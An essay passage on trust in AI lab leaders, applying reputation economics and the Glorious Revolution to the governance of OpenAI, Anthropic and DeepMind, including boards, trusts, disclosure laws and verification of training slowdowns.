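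If all three reports come from one informant, they may deserve much less weight. An observer who counts them as a single incident stops at 40% instead of 2%, a difference large enough to decide whether a board should fire someone at once or investigate first. Sutskever's memo about Altman raised this problem because it relied heavily on Murati.

An informant who might be hostile makes the problem worse. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the informant would accuse the leader regardless of what happened, and that real incidents occur 60% of the time with a dishonest leader and 10% with an honest one. One accusation then lowers trust in the leader from 80% to 67%. If the informant makes an accusation on all three of three occasions, trust falls only to 73%, because repeated accusations make it more likely that the informant is hostile.

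Counting three reports from one informant as one can also understate the evidence. If the informant hands over the leader's own messages, and these show three different lies, each lie is separate evidence even though one person collected them. But the informant may have chosen the messages selectively. An executive who sends tens of thousands of messages will have written a few that look terrible out of context, so it matters how many ordinary ones the informant left out.

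### Why reputations fade

A well-trusted leader loses very little trust from a single incident. If people are 99% sure a leader is honest, an incident that is six times as likely under a dishonest leader as under an honest one lowers their confidence only to 94%. If they were 50% sure, the same incident would lower it to 14%.

*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) shows that when others see a player's actions only imperfectly, the player cannot keep up a reputation forever for behaviour that goes against their own interests. In the model, a long-lived player deals with a series of others who see only a noisy sign of what the player did, just as people may be unsure whether a leader broke a promise or was misunderstood. Once trust is very high, one more suspicious sign barely affects it, so an opportunist can cheat a little with almost no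 consequence. But an opportunist who keeps cheating produces suspicious signs more often than an honest person would, and the others eventually work out who they are dealing with. If they could see every action perfectly, a reputation could last, because a single lapse would give the player away and bring immediate punishment.

This fits how several colleagues slowly came to distrust Altman. It doesn't prove that they were right, since an honest leader will sometimes have a run of unlucky incidents, and people who are already suspicious notice more of them. The theorem also guarantees only that the truth comes out in the very long run, and AGI could arrive before then.

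Cripps and colleagues conclude that a reputation can last only if something keeps renewing the uncertainty about a player's type. A change of leader renews it because customers and staff don't yet know what the new person is like, which gives the new leader a reason to earn their trust.

### Can a lab have its own reputation?

If a lab's reputation were separate from its leader's, people might trust the lab without trusting the person. *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (Kreps 1990) explains how a firm's reputation can keep its owner honest. People have less reason to protect their own good name as they near retirement, but a firm can outlive its owner, who can sell its name. Suppose an owner could gain $5 million by cheating customers in their last year, or sell the firm's name for $20 million if customers still trusted it. The owner stays honest because a buyer won't pay for a name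 that customers distrust.

*What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) argues that if customers can't see that a firm has changed hands, both honest and dishonest people will buy good names. A respected name is then weaker evidence about whoever is using it. Outsiders notice when an AI lab gets a new chief executive, but they may not notice when its safety staff leave and others take over the work under the same name.

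Jean Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996) models groups whose members' past conduct is only partly visible. Outsiders judge each member partly by the group's reputation. If that reputation is bad, new members gain little by being honest, because outsiders will suspect them anyway. New members may then behave as badly as expected, and the group's bad reputation can last long after the people who earned it have left. A lab that replaced a distrusted leader might therefore remain distrusted for years. For the same reason, a researcher who resigns because of "leadership" may be reacting to what earlier leaders did.

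The leading AI labs are still young, and the public identifies most of them with one or two people. Their chief executives can't easily sell a lab's good reputation and retire, because much of it would leave with them. For now, distrust of Altman is likely to become distrust of OpenAI, and trust in Amodei probably accounts for much of the trust in Anthropic.

### Few rounds, secrecy and a final prize

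The models of reputation assume conditions that AI labs only partly meet. In these models, observers need many rounds to learn whether someone is honest or opportunistic. A lab makes thousands of decisions a year, but in most of them a leader loses little by being honest. An honest leader and a careful opportunist behave differently only when telling the truth would mean losing a major contract, a product launch or their job, and a board might see five such occasions in ten years.

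Secrecy further reduces the evidence that labs have about each other. Labs hide unreleased models, private negotiations and internal safety results, often for good commercial or security reasons. Rivals therefore have to rely on public statements and former employees' accounts. Former employees know a great deal, but they are more likely than those who stayed to have had a grievance.

The possibility of a final prize is the most serious difficulty. If the relationship between a leader and everyone else has a 10% chance of ending each year, it will last on average nine more years after this one. If cheating destroys all future trust, a selfish leader stays honest only while cheating is worth less to them than about nine years of being trusted. That is enough to deter them from padding their expenses, but control of the first AGI might be worth far more than nine years of goodwill. It might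 also put the winner beyond punishment, and the winner would then no longer need a reputation.

This argument is weaker if AGI arrives gradually. A leader who can't tell which model will be decisive has to keep behaving well, and if several labs stay close together, there may never be one decisive model. But the people who founded labs out of distrust mostly expected a decisive prize, and even a spotless record gives limited reassurance to someone who expects one. No leader has yet been in a position where nobody could stop them, so a good record only shows how a leader behaved while others still had that power.

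## Whether institutions can replace trust in a person

Institutional safeguards, such as boards, trusts, laws and outside inspections, are meant to constrain whoever leads a lab. They are intended to ensure that someone can still stop the leader when the stakes are highest, which is when the leader's past good conduct is least reassuring. If safeguards worked well enough, a researcher could believe the chief executive was a liar and still see no need to start a rival lab.

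A safeguard has to meet five tests before a leader's character matters much less:

- **Independent appointment.** The leader doesn't choose, pay or dismiss the people who do the checking.
- **Its own information.** The checkers can learn what is going on without relying on the leader's account.
- **Power to act.** They can block a decision or remove the person who made it.
- **Survival.** They can still use that power when staff, investors and suppliers side with the leader.
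- **Outside enforcement.** A court or regulator can step in if insiders ignore the rules or rewrite them.

OpenAI's board had the legal power to fire Altman in 2023, but it relied on screenshots from one executive and gave way to pressure from the staff and Microsoft within five days.

### How English kings became better borrowers

The standard example of a safeguard that replaced trust in a person comes from royal finance. England's Stuart kings often needed to borrow money for wars and were bad at paying it back. They forced wealthy subjects to lend to them, and in 1672 Charles II suspended payments on more than £1 million he owed London's bankers. Lenders had little recourse because the king could dismiss judges who ruled against him.

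North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argue that kings defaulted on loans because of their position more than their character. Concern for his reputation should deter a king from defaulting, since it makes later borrowing harder, but a king who might lose a war this year cares little about the terms of a loan ten years from now. An AI lab's leader who expects a decisive prize faces much the same temptation to break commitments.

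In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament's supporters drove out James II and put William III and Mary II on the throne. The Crown could no longer raise taxes or suspend laws without Parliament's consent, and Parliament began to check how the government spent its money. A 1701 law also barred the king from dismissing judges at will. Parliament's side had removed two kings in 40 years, so the next king had reason to take its objections seriously.

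The government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, during an expensive war with France. It paid 14% on some long-term loans in the early 1690s but only 3% by the 1730s. Greater personal trust in William than in James presumably doesn't explain all of the increase in lending. North and Weingast conclude that people lent more because the new arrangements made the government's promises believable.

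Other historians think this account is too simple. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, summarizes two of their objections: the most important reforms came gradually before 1688, and neither interest rates nor the protection of property improved sharply afterwards. Taxes also rose a great deal, so lenders may simply have noticed that the government had more money to repay them. Cox still thinks the revolution mattered, but credits a different set of constitutional reforms. The political scientist David Stasavage has argued that borrowing became reliably cheap only once the Whigs, the party many of the lenders supported, were firmly in power. If he is right, who held office still mattered under the new rules.

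The English case suggests that constraints can make a ruler's promises more believable without making the ruler a better person. But people may take decades to rely on those constraints, and AI labs may not have that long.

Two features of the English arrangement are missing from most AI labs. Parliament controlled money, which the king could not do without. Its members also had selfish reasons to hold him to his word, since they and people like them paid the taxes and made many of the loans.

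The table applies the five tests to England and to three AI labs.

| Test | England after 1688 | DeepMind's ethics board | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent appointment | Mostly | Doubtful | Partly | Partly |
| Its own information | Yes, through audits | No sign of it | Partly | Partly |
| Power to act | Yes | On paper | Yes, including over releases | Yes, over most board seats |
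| Survival | Yes | No | Not tested since 2023 | Not tested |
| Outside enforcement | Weak, though lenders could stop lending | None known | Two state attorneys general | Mainly lawsuits by shareholders |

### DeepMind's ethics board

When DeepMind's founders sold the company in 2014, they made Google agree to an ethics board. According to a 2019 article in The Economist's magazine *1843*, the agreement gave this board control of any AGI technology DeepMind created. On paper, no other lab has given outsiders so much power over the technology people feared.

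Google never published a list of the board's members. The New York Times later reported that Musk hosted a board meeting at SpaceX in 2015, and the board apparently never met again. A few months later, Musk was funding OpenAI. He was a poor choice for an independent overseer because he distrusted Page and was about to become a competitor.

DeepMind's founders then spent years trying to get more independence from Google. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had asked for a legal structure like those used by nonprofits, arguing that no single company should control such powerful AI. Google refused, and the talks ended that year. Google had a reasonable case, since it had bought the lab and was covering its large losses. In 2019 alone, its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. Hassabis depended on Google for money much as the Stuart kings depended on Parliament,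 but Google opposed the new constraints, whereas Parliament had wanted them.

The failed bid is also some evidence against Musk's fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", because someone planning that would be unlikely to ask for an outside board with control over AGI. But the evidence isn't conclusive, since a lab independent of Google might also have given Hassabis more freedom, depending on who sat on its board.

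### OpenAI after the 2025 agreements

OpenAI's nonprofit is a charity, so state attorneys general could object when the company wanted to restructure. In October 2025, after negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the corporation. Under a memorandum with California's attorney general, the Foundation can appoint and remove every director, as Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

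The memorandum also strengthened the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can order changes to safety procedures and halt a release even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. Delaware's attorney general announced a further condition that the company's directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security.

The committee's veto closely resembles the one Dario Amodei reportedly asked for in 2020. But Amodei led the team that would have held that veto, whereas the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a university professor. An independent veto might have kept Amodei at OpenAI longer, though there is no way to know, because the committee's veto came five years too late.

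The new structure is weaker on independence. When it took effect, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, thinks the final agreement protects the mission better than earlier proposals did, but she told Stokel-Walker that for directors with both roles "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI has tried to reduce this problem. Kolter serves only on the Foundation's board, and in September 2026 the Foundation added Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI and was later one of Anthropic's first trustees. Christiano is a nonvoting observer on the company's board.

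Oversight can also fail for lack of information. An internal group of OpenAI employees assesses each model and recommends safeguards. Altman or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can overrule that decision, but it needs to know that something is wrong. A leader could mislead the committee in the same ways the former directors accused Altman of misleading them, an accusation he denies.

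The agreements did not solve the old board's main problem either, because no legal document can stop researchers from resigning. If the Foundation fired Altman, the staff might send another letter threatening to quit. But if the Foundation gave in, it would have to answer to two attorneys general, who were much less of a concern for the directors in 2023. Both attorneys general are elected, so how firmly they enforce the agreements will depend partly on who wins.

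### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they feared commercial pressure, and they designed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to resist it. The Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. It owns a single special Class T share, which lets it choose four of the company's seven directors.

Outsiders long found it hard to judge how effective Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) reported that the trust agreement was still private in October 2026. Later that month, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document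 it filed to sell shares to the public, disclosed more about the trust.

| Share class | Holder | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Up to 49.9% of general votes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on certain limited matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes |
| N | Mainly partners such as Amazon and Google | Almost no votes |
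| T | The trust | Election and removal of most directors |

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders' share would give the company's leaders extra votes for the first time. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that nobody can dilute this share by issuing more stock, so the founders keep their majority even if they give away nearly all their other shares. The founders' share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven remaining, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

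Dario Amodei needs the support of other founders to use the Class F votes. This meets one demand that Brockman and Sutskever made in 2017, that no single person should have absolute control. If most of the founders can't agree, those votes generally follow the votes of the Class A shareholders. But two of the seven founders are siblings, and all seven left OpenAI together, so they are less likely to stand up to one another than seven strangers.

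The evidence for the trust's independence is mixed. The trustees choose their own successors, and Anthropic (2026) says they hold no equity and are independent of its management and investors. But the founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people in this way is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

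English members of Parliament watched over public spending because their own money was at stake. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, which protects them from the profit motive but also means that they lose little if they do nothing. Their oversight therefore depends on their caring about the mission, or at least about their own reputations.

Four trustees were in office when Anthropic filed:

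- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs a global health organisation.
- Richard Fontaine runs a think tank on national security.
- Ben Bernanke was chairman of the Federal Reserve.
- Christopher Stubbs is a physicist at Harvard.

The trustees are distinguished people with no obvious reason to flatter Amodei, but none of them became known for work in AI safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. The two directors on the board's safety and risk committee, the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, also come from other fields. Expertise matters because someone who can't tell whether a safety report is sound has to trust whoever wrote it.

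The trust's power is also indirect. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says the trust can stop company decisions, but Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) says Anthropic explicitly denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management. The trustees get advance notice of some major steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, so they could ask their directors to object. Frazier had seen nothing requiring management to let the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. OpenAI's structure is stronger here because its committee has a written power to halt releases.

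The trust keeps its majority on the board only if it fills its seats. One of its four directors resigned in May 2026, and by early October the trust hadn't replaced him, though it was free to do so. That left three directors on each side. Under the rules at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, usually broke ties, so during those months the trust's directors could have lost a vote to the person the trust was meant to check.

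On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the founders can also overrule the trust if the employees support them. In 2023, OpenAI's staff had to improvise a revolt to get their way, whereas Anthropic has given its staff a formal role. This could protect the company from foolish trustees, but it also makes the trust weakest against a leader whose staff admire him, which was the old OpenAI board's problem.

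One argument for being able to overrule guardians is that guardians whom nobody can remove are themselves unaccountable leaders. A safeguard that passes every test might therefore create the problem it was supposed to solve. Fortune (2026) compares AI labs with the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board kept control of its social mission after Unilever bought the company. The law professor Jesse Fried complained that the board's members "could do whatever they wanted" regardless of the cost to Unilever, and that nobody could easily remove them.

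Outside enforcement is weak. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic's listing in November therefore made suing much easier. But shareholders mostly want higher profits, and courts give directors a lot of room to balance profit against the public purpose.

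Anthropic has also planned for its founders' departure. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, once the founders' special share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder. But for now, the company is using an exemption for companies controlled by one holder to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors.

Musk and Murati had both complained about Altman's use of power, yet press reports suggest that each held more formal control over their own company than Altman does at OpenAI. xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation in 2024, CNBC later reported, and now belongs to SpaceX, which Musk controls. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Murati's vote on the Thinking Machines board outweighed those of all the other directors combined.

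### Promises a lab makes to itself

A lab can also bind itself by publishing rules in advance. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it removed the commitment to hold back even if other labs did not.

The board could change the policy after consulting the trust, so the company could release itself from its own promise, just as a Stuart king could from a promise to repay a loan. The promise was much easier to keep while the models were weak, and the company dropped it as keeping it was becoming harder.

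Anthropic had a serious reason for the change. If a careful lab stops while the others continue, less careful people may build equally dangerous AI. But this was just as true in 2023. A company that makes an unconditional promise and later adds a condition it should have foreseen has either planned badly or promised more than it meant to deliver. OpenAI included a condition earlier. In 2025 it reserved the right to relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. That gave people less to rely on, though it was arguably more candid.

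On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers objected that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the dropped commitments. According to The Next Web, the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

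Anthropic's filing supports part of the charge. Mowshowitz reads the company's core business plan as automating AI research, and notes that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. The same description fits OpenAI at least as well, so whether it makes Anthropic unsafe depends on the comparison. The statement is also harder to interpret because its signers are so varied. Someone who thinks Anthropic is too reckless could sign it, and so could someone who thinks it is hypocritical for asking others to slow down.

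Dario Amodei's essay of November 30 contains Anthropic's best answer, whether or not he meant it as one. In it he combined his "Race to the Top" argument with a call for laws that would bind every lab, and announced the training delay. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down by itself. To its credit, the company did more than it was obliged to do. But because the delay was voluntary, outsiders had to rely on Amodei's judgement, and they will have to rely on it again next time.

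Daniela Amodei seems to accept the general point. In her foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), she writes that the company has made significant progress "but I wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith." But the company wrote the assessment that follows, except for a closing commentary from the trust.

The statement is about Anthropic as an institution and would make as much sense under another chief executive. More than 1,000 people were now saying roughly the same thing about Anthropic that Dario Amodei had said about OpenAI in 2019.

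### Whistleblowers and disclosure

Laws can supply information that a lab's leader doesn't control, which is what boards most often lack. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. It also forbids them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about whether they are following their framework. This makes one kind of dishonesty, previously a matter of a leader's character, a violation that the state's attorney general can punish.

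The law also protects employees who work on serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger. Large developers must give them an anonymous channel and pass the reports to directors at least every three months, but not to any director or officer whom a report accuses. If OpenAI had had such a channel in 2023, its directors might have learned of a false claim about a safety review through an official report.

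The channel would have covered only some of the complaints about Altman. Telling two colleagues different things about who will run research isn't a catastrophic danger, though it may be how people come to distrust a leader. The penalties are also small, at most $1 million per violation. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

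The European Union's AI Act is tougher. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, secure their models and report incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission employs its own evaluators, so in principle it doesn't have to rely on any chief executive's account of what a model can do.

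But the Act largely exempts research and testing that happens before a model reaches the market. This exemption suits ordinary products, which harm nobody before they are sold. It suits AGI less well, because people who distrust a lab's leader worry about what he might do with a model he keeps to himself. SB 53 partly covers this by requiring large developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, though the state still has to rely on the developers' own work.

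### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

In his November essay, Amodei asked for American legislation that would go further. Frontier labs would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators working inside the company. The government could block dangerous training. After training a much stronger model, a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

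These measures would do well on the tests of information, power and outside enforcement, and would apply to Amodei as much as to Altman. Axios reported that David Sacks dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", the same charge he had made against the call for a slowdown in September.

Sacks has a point, because established companies can often afford to comply with rules that ruin smaller ones. Anthropic has just raised a lot of money and could easily pay for compliance staff. A mandatory waiting period would also favor whichever lab had the best model on the market when it began. And if the labs' former employees write the tests, which is likely because few people have the expertise, the rules may reflect what the labs already do.

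A rule can benefit the company that proposes it and still be a good rule, so Amodei's motives don't settle the matter. It would be more useful to look at whom the rules burden. Requiring an expensive licence for every small model would keep out start-ups far more effectively than a law that covers only the few companies training the most powerful models. By that standard, Amodei's plan looks less like capture than Sacks suggests, though much would depend on where Congress set the threshold. Sacks had worked in an administration that mostly opposed regulating AI, so his objection deserves the same scrutiny as Amodei's proposal.

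A more serious problem is that somebody also has to hold the power to block training, and officials could use it against a company they disliked for other reasons. Whoever was right in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, it gave lab leaders a reason to ask who will run an agency with that power in ten years. Court review of officials' decisions and published criteria for blocking a training run would reduce the danger.

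### Checking that a lab has slowed down

Constantin (2026) writes in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that by September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was calling for the industry to slow down and arguing that no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed. In Sutskever's account, Altman had told conflicting stories to colleagues, including Pachocki. Rivals who have read that account may want to confirm a slowdown at OpenAI for themselves.

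Large training runs are the easiest part to check. They need many thousands of specialised chips, made by a few suppliers and housed in buildings that use as much electricity as a city. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* sets out one scheme for using this:

1. Chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training.
2. The developer keeps a full record of how it trained the model.
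3. Inspectors take some of the chips, compare the snapshots with the record, and repeat short stretches of the training to see whether they get the same result.
4. Regulators track who owns the chips, so that nobody can train a model on chips the inspectors don't know about.

The inspectors never have to decide whether the chief executive is honest. Like Parliament's control of money, the scheme works through something the leader needs. But it requires chip makers to cooperate, and parts of it still need engineering work.

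It is much harder to check whether a lab has slowed its research. On the day Pachocki made his call, OpenAI reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a human worked. A lab could postpone its next big training run, as Anthropic has, while thousands of agents keep looking for better methods in small experiments. From outside, chips running those experiments look much like chips serving customers. Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait would also be hard to check, because an inspector would need to know which model was helping the researchers.

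Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to accept evaluators inside their labs, who could read internal logs and talk to staff. These evaluators would be more useful if an outside body chose them and the lab couldn't dismiss them. They would also see valuable secrets, so each lab would have to trust them not to pass these to a competitor. An agreement with China would be even harder, since each country would have to let the other's inspectors near its best technology.

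Inspectors would also have to notice cheating quickly, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. An annual inspection would be nearly useless when American labs are usually only a few months apart.

Good verification could still make up for a lot of distrust. In the earlier example of two labs deciding whether to pause, even the bitterest enemies needed to be only a little over 80% sure that the other would pause, and inspectors might be able to provide that confidence. But inspectors couldn't settle who should control AGI once the pause ended.

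### Does trust only move somewhere else?

Every safeguard needs people to run it. Somebody has to appoint the trustees, write the reports they read and enforce the law. A sceptic can therefore argue that institutions only transfer trust from Altman or Amodei to people the public knows even less about.

This is true, but the risk does not necessarily stay the same. Suppose five trustees judge independently, and each has a 20% chance of failing to recognise an unfit leader and a 10% chance of wrongly turning against a fit one. These invented numbers illustrate how much the outcome depends on how many trustees have to agree.

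| Who can remove the leader | Chance that an unfit leader stays | Chance that a fit leader is removed |
|---|---|---|
| One trustee acting as sole judge | 20% | 10% |
| Any one of the five | 0.03% | 41% |
| At least three of the five | 6% | 0.9% |
| All five together | 67% | 0.001% |

Both errors are much rarer with a majority vote than with a single judge, even though the individual trustees are no wiser or more honest. Founding a rival lab is closer to the second row, because one person who distrusts a leader can act even if everyone else disagrees. A board that people trusted would move some of these decisions to the third row, which is probably the best argument that safeguards could reduce the number of new labs founded out of distrust.

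The benefit of having five trustees depends on their making their mistakes independently. If there is a 10% chance that something misleads all five at once, the chance that an unfit leader survives a majority vote rises from 6% to about 15%, not much better than a single judge would do. Trustees who share a background, owe their seats to the same founders and read the same briefing from management are likely to make the same mistakes. Giving trustees different sources of information would therefore help more than adding a sixth trustee. For the same reason, a board, an attorney general and a foreign regulator who can each act separately protect better than one very powerful body.

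Safeguards can also work when the people who enforce them are no more virtuous than the leader. Parliament's members protected lenders partly out of self-interest. An attorney general who wants to be governor, a journalist who wants a story and a rival who wants to expose a cheat may all help keep a lab honest for reasons unrelated to humanity's future. To evade these safeguards, a leader would have to corrupt or fool many people with different motives, and a single refusal might expose the attempt.

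However, this protection depends on a lab needing many people. In 2023, Altman's staff used their power to restore him, but they could have used it against him. Brockman and Sutskever warned in 2017 that threats to leave would lose their force, and this may still come true. As agents take over more of the research, a leader will have fewer colleagues who could refuse an order, report a lie or resign. Checks that rely on staff will then weaken, and more will depend on outsiders who control chips, electricity or access to markets.
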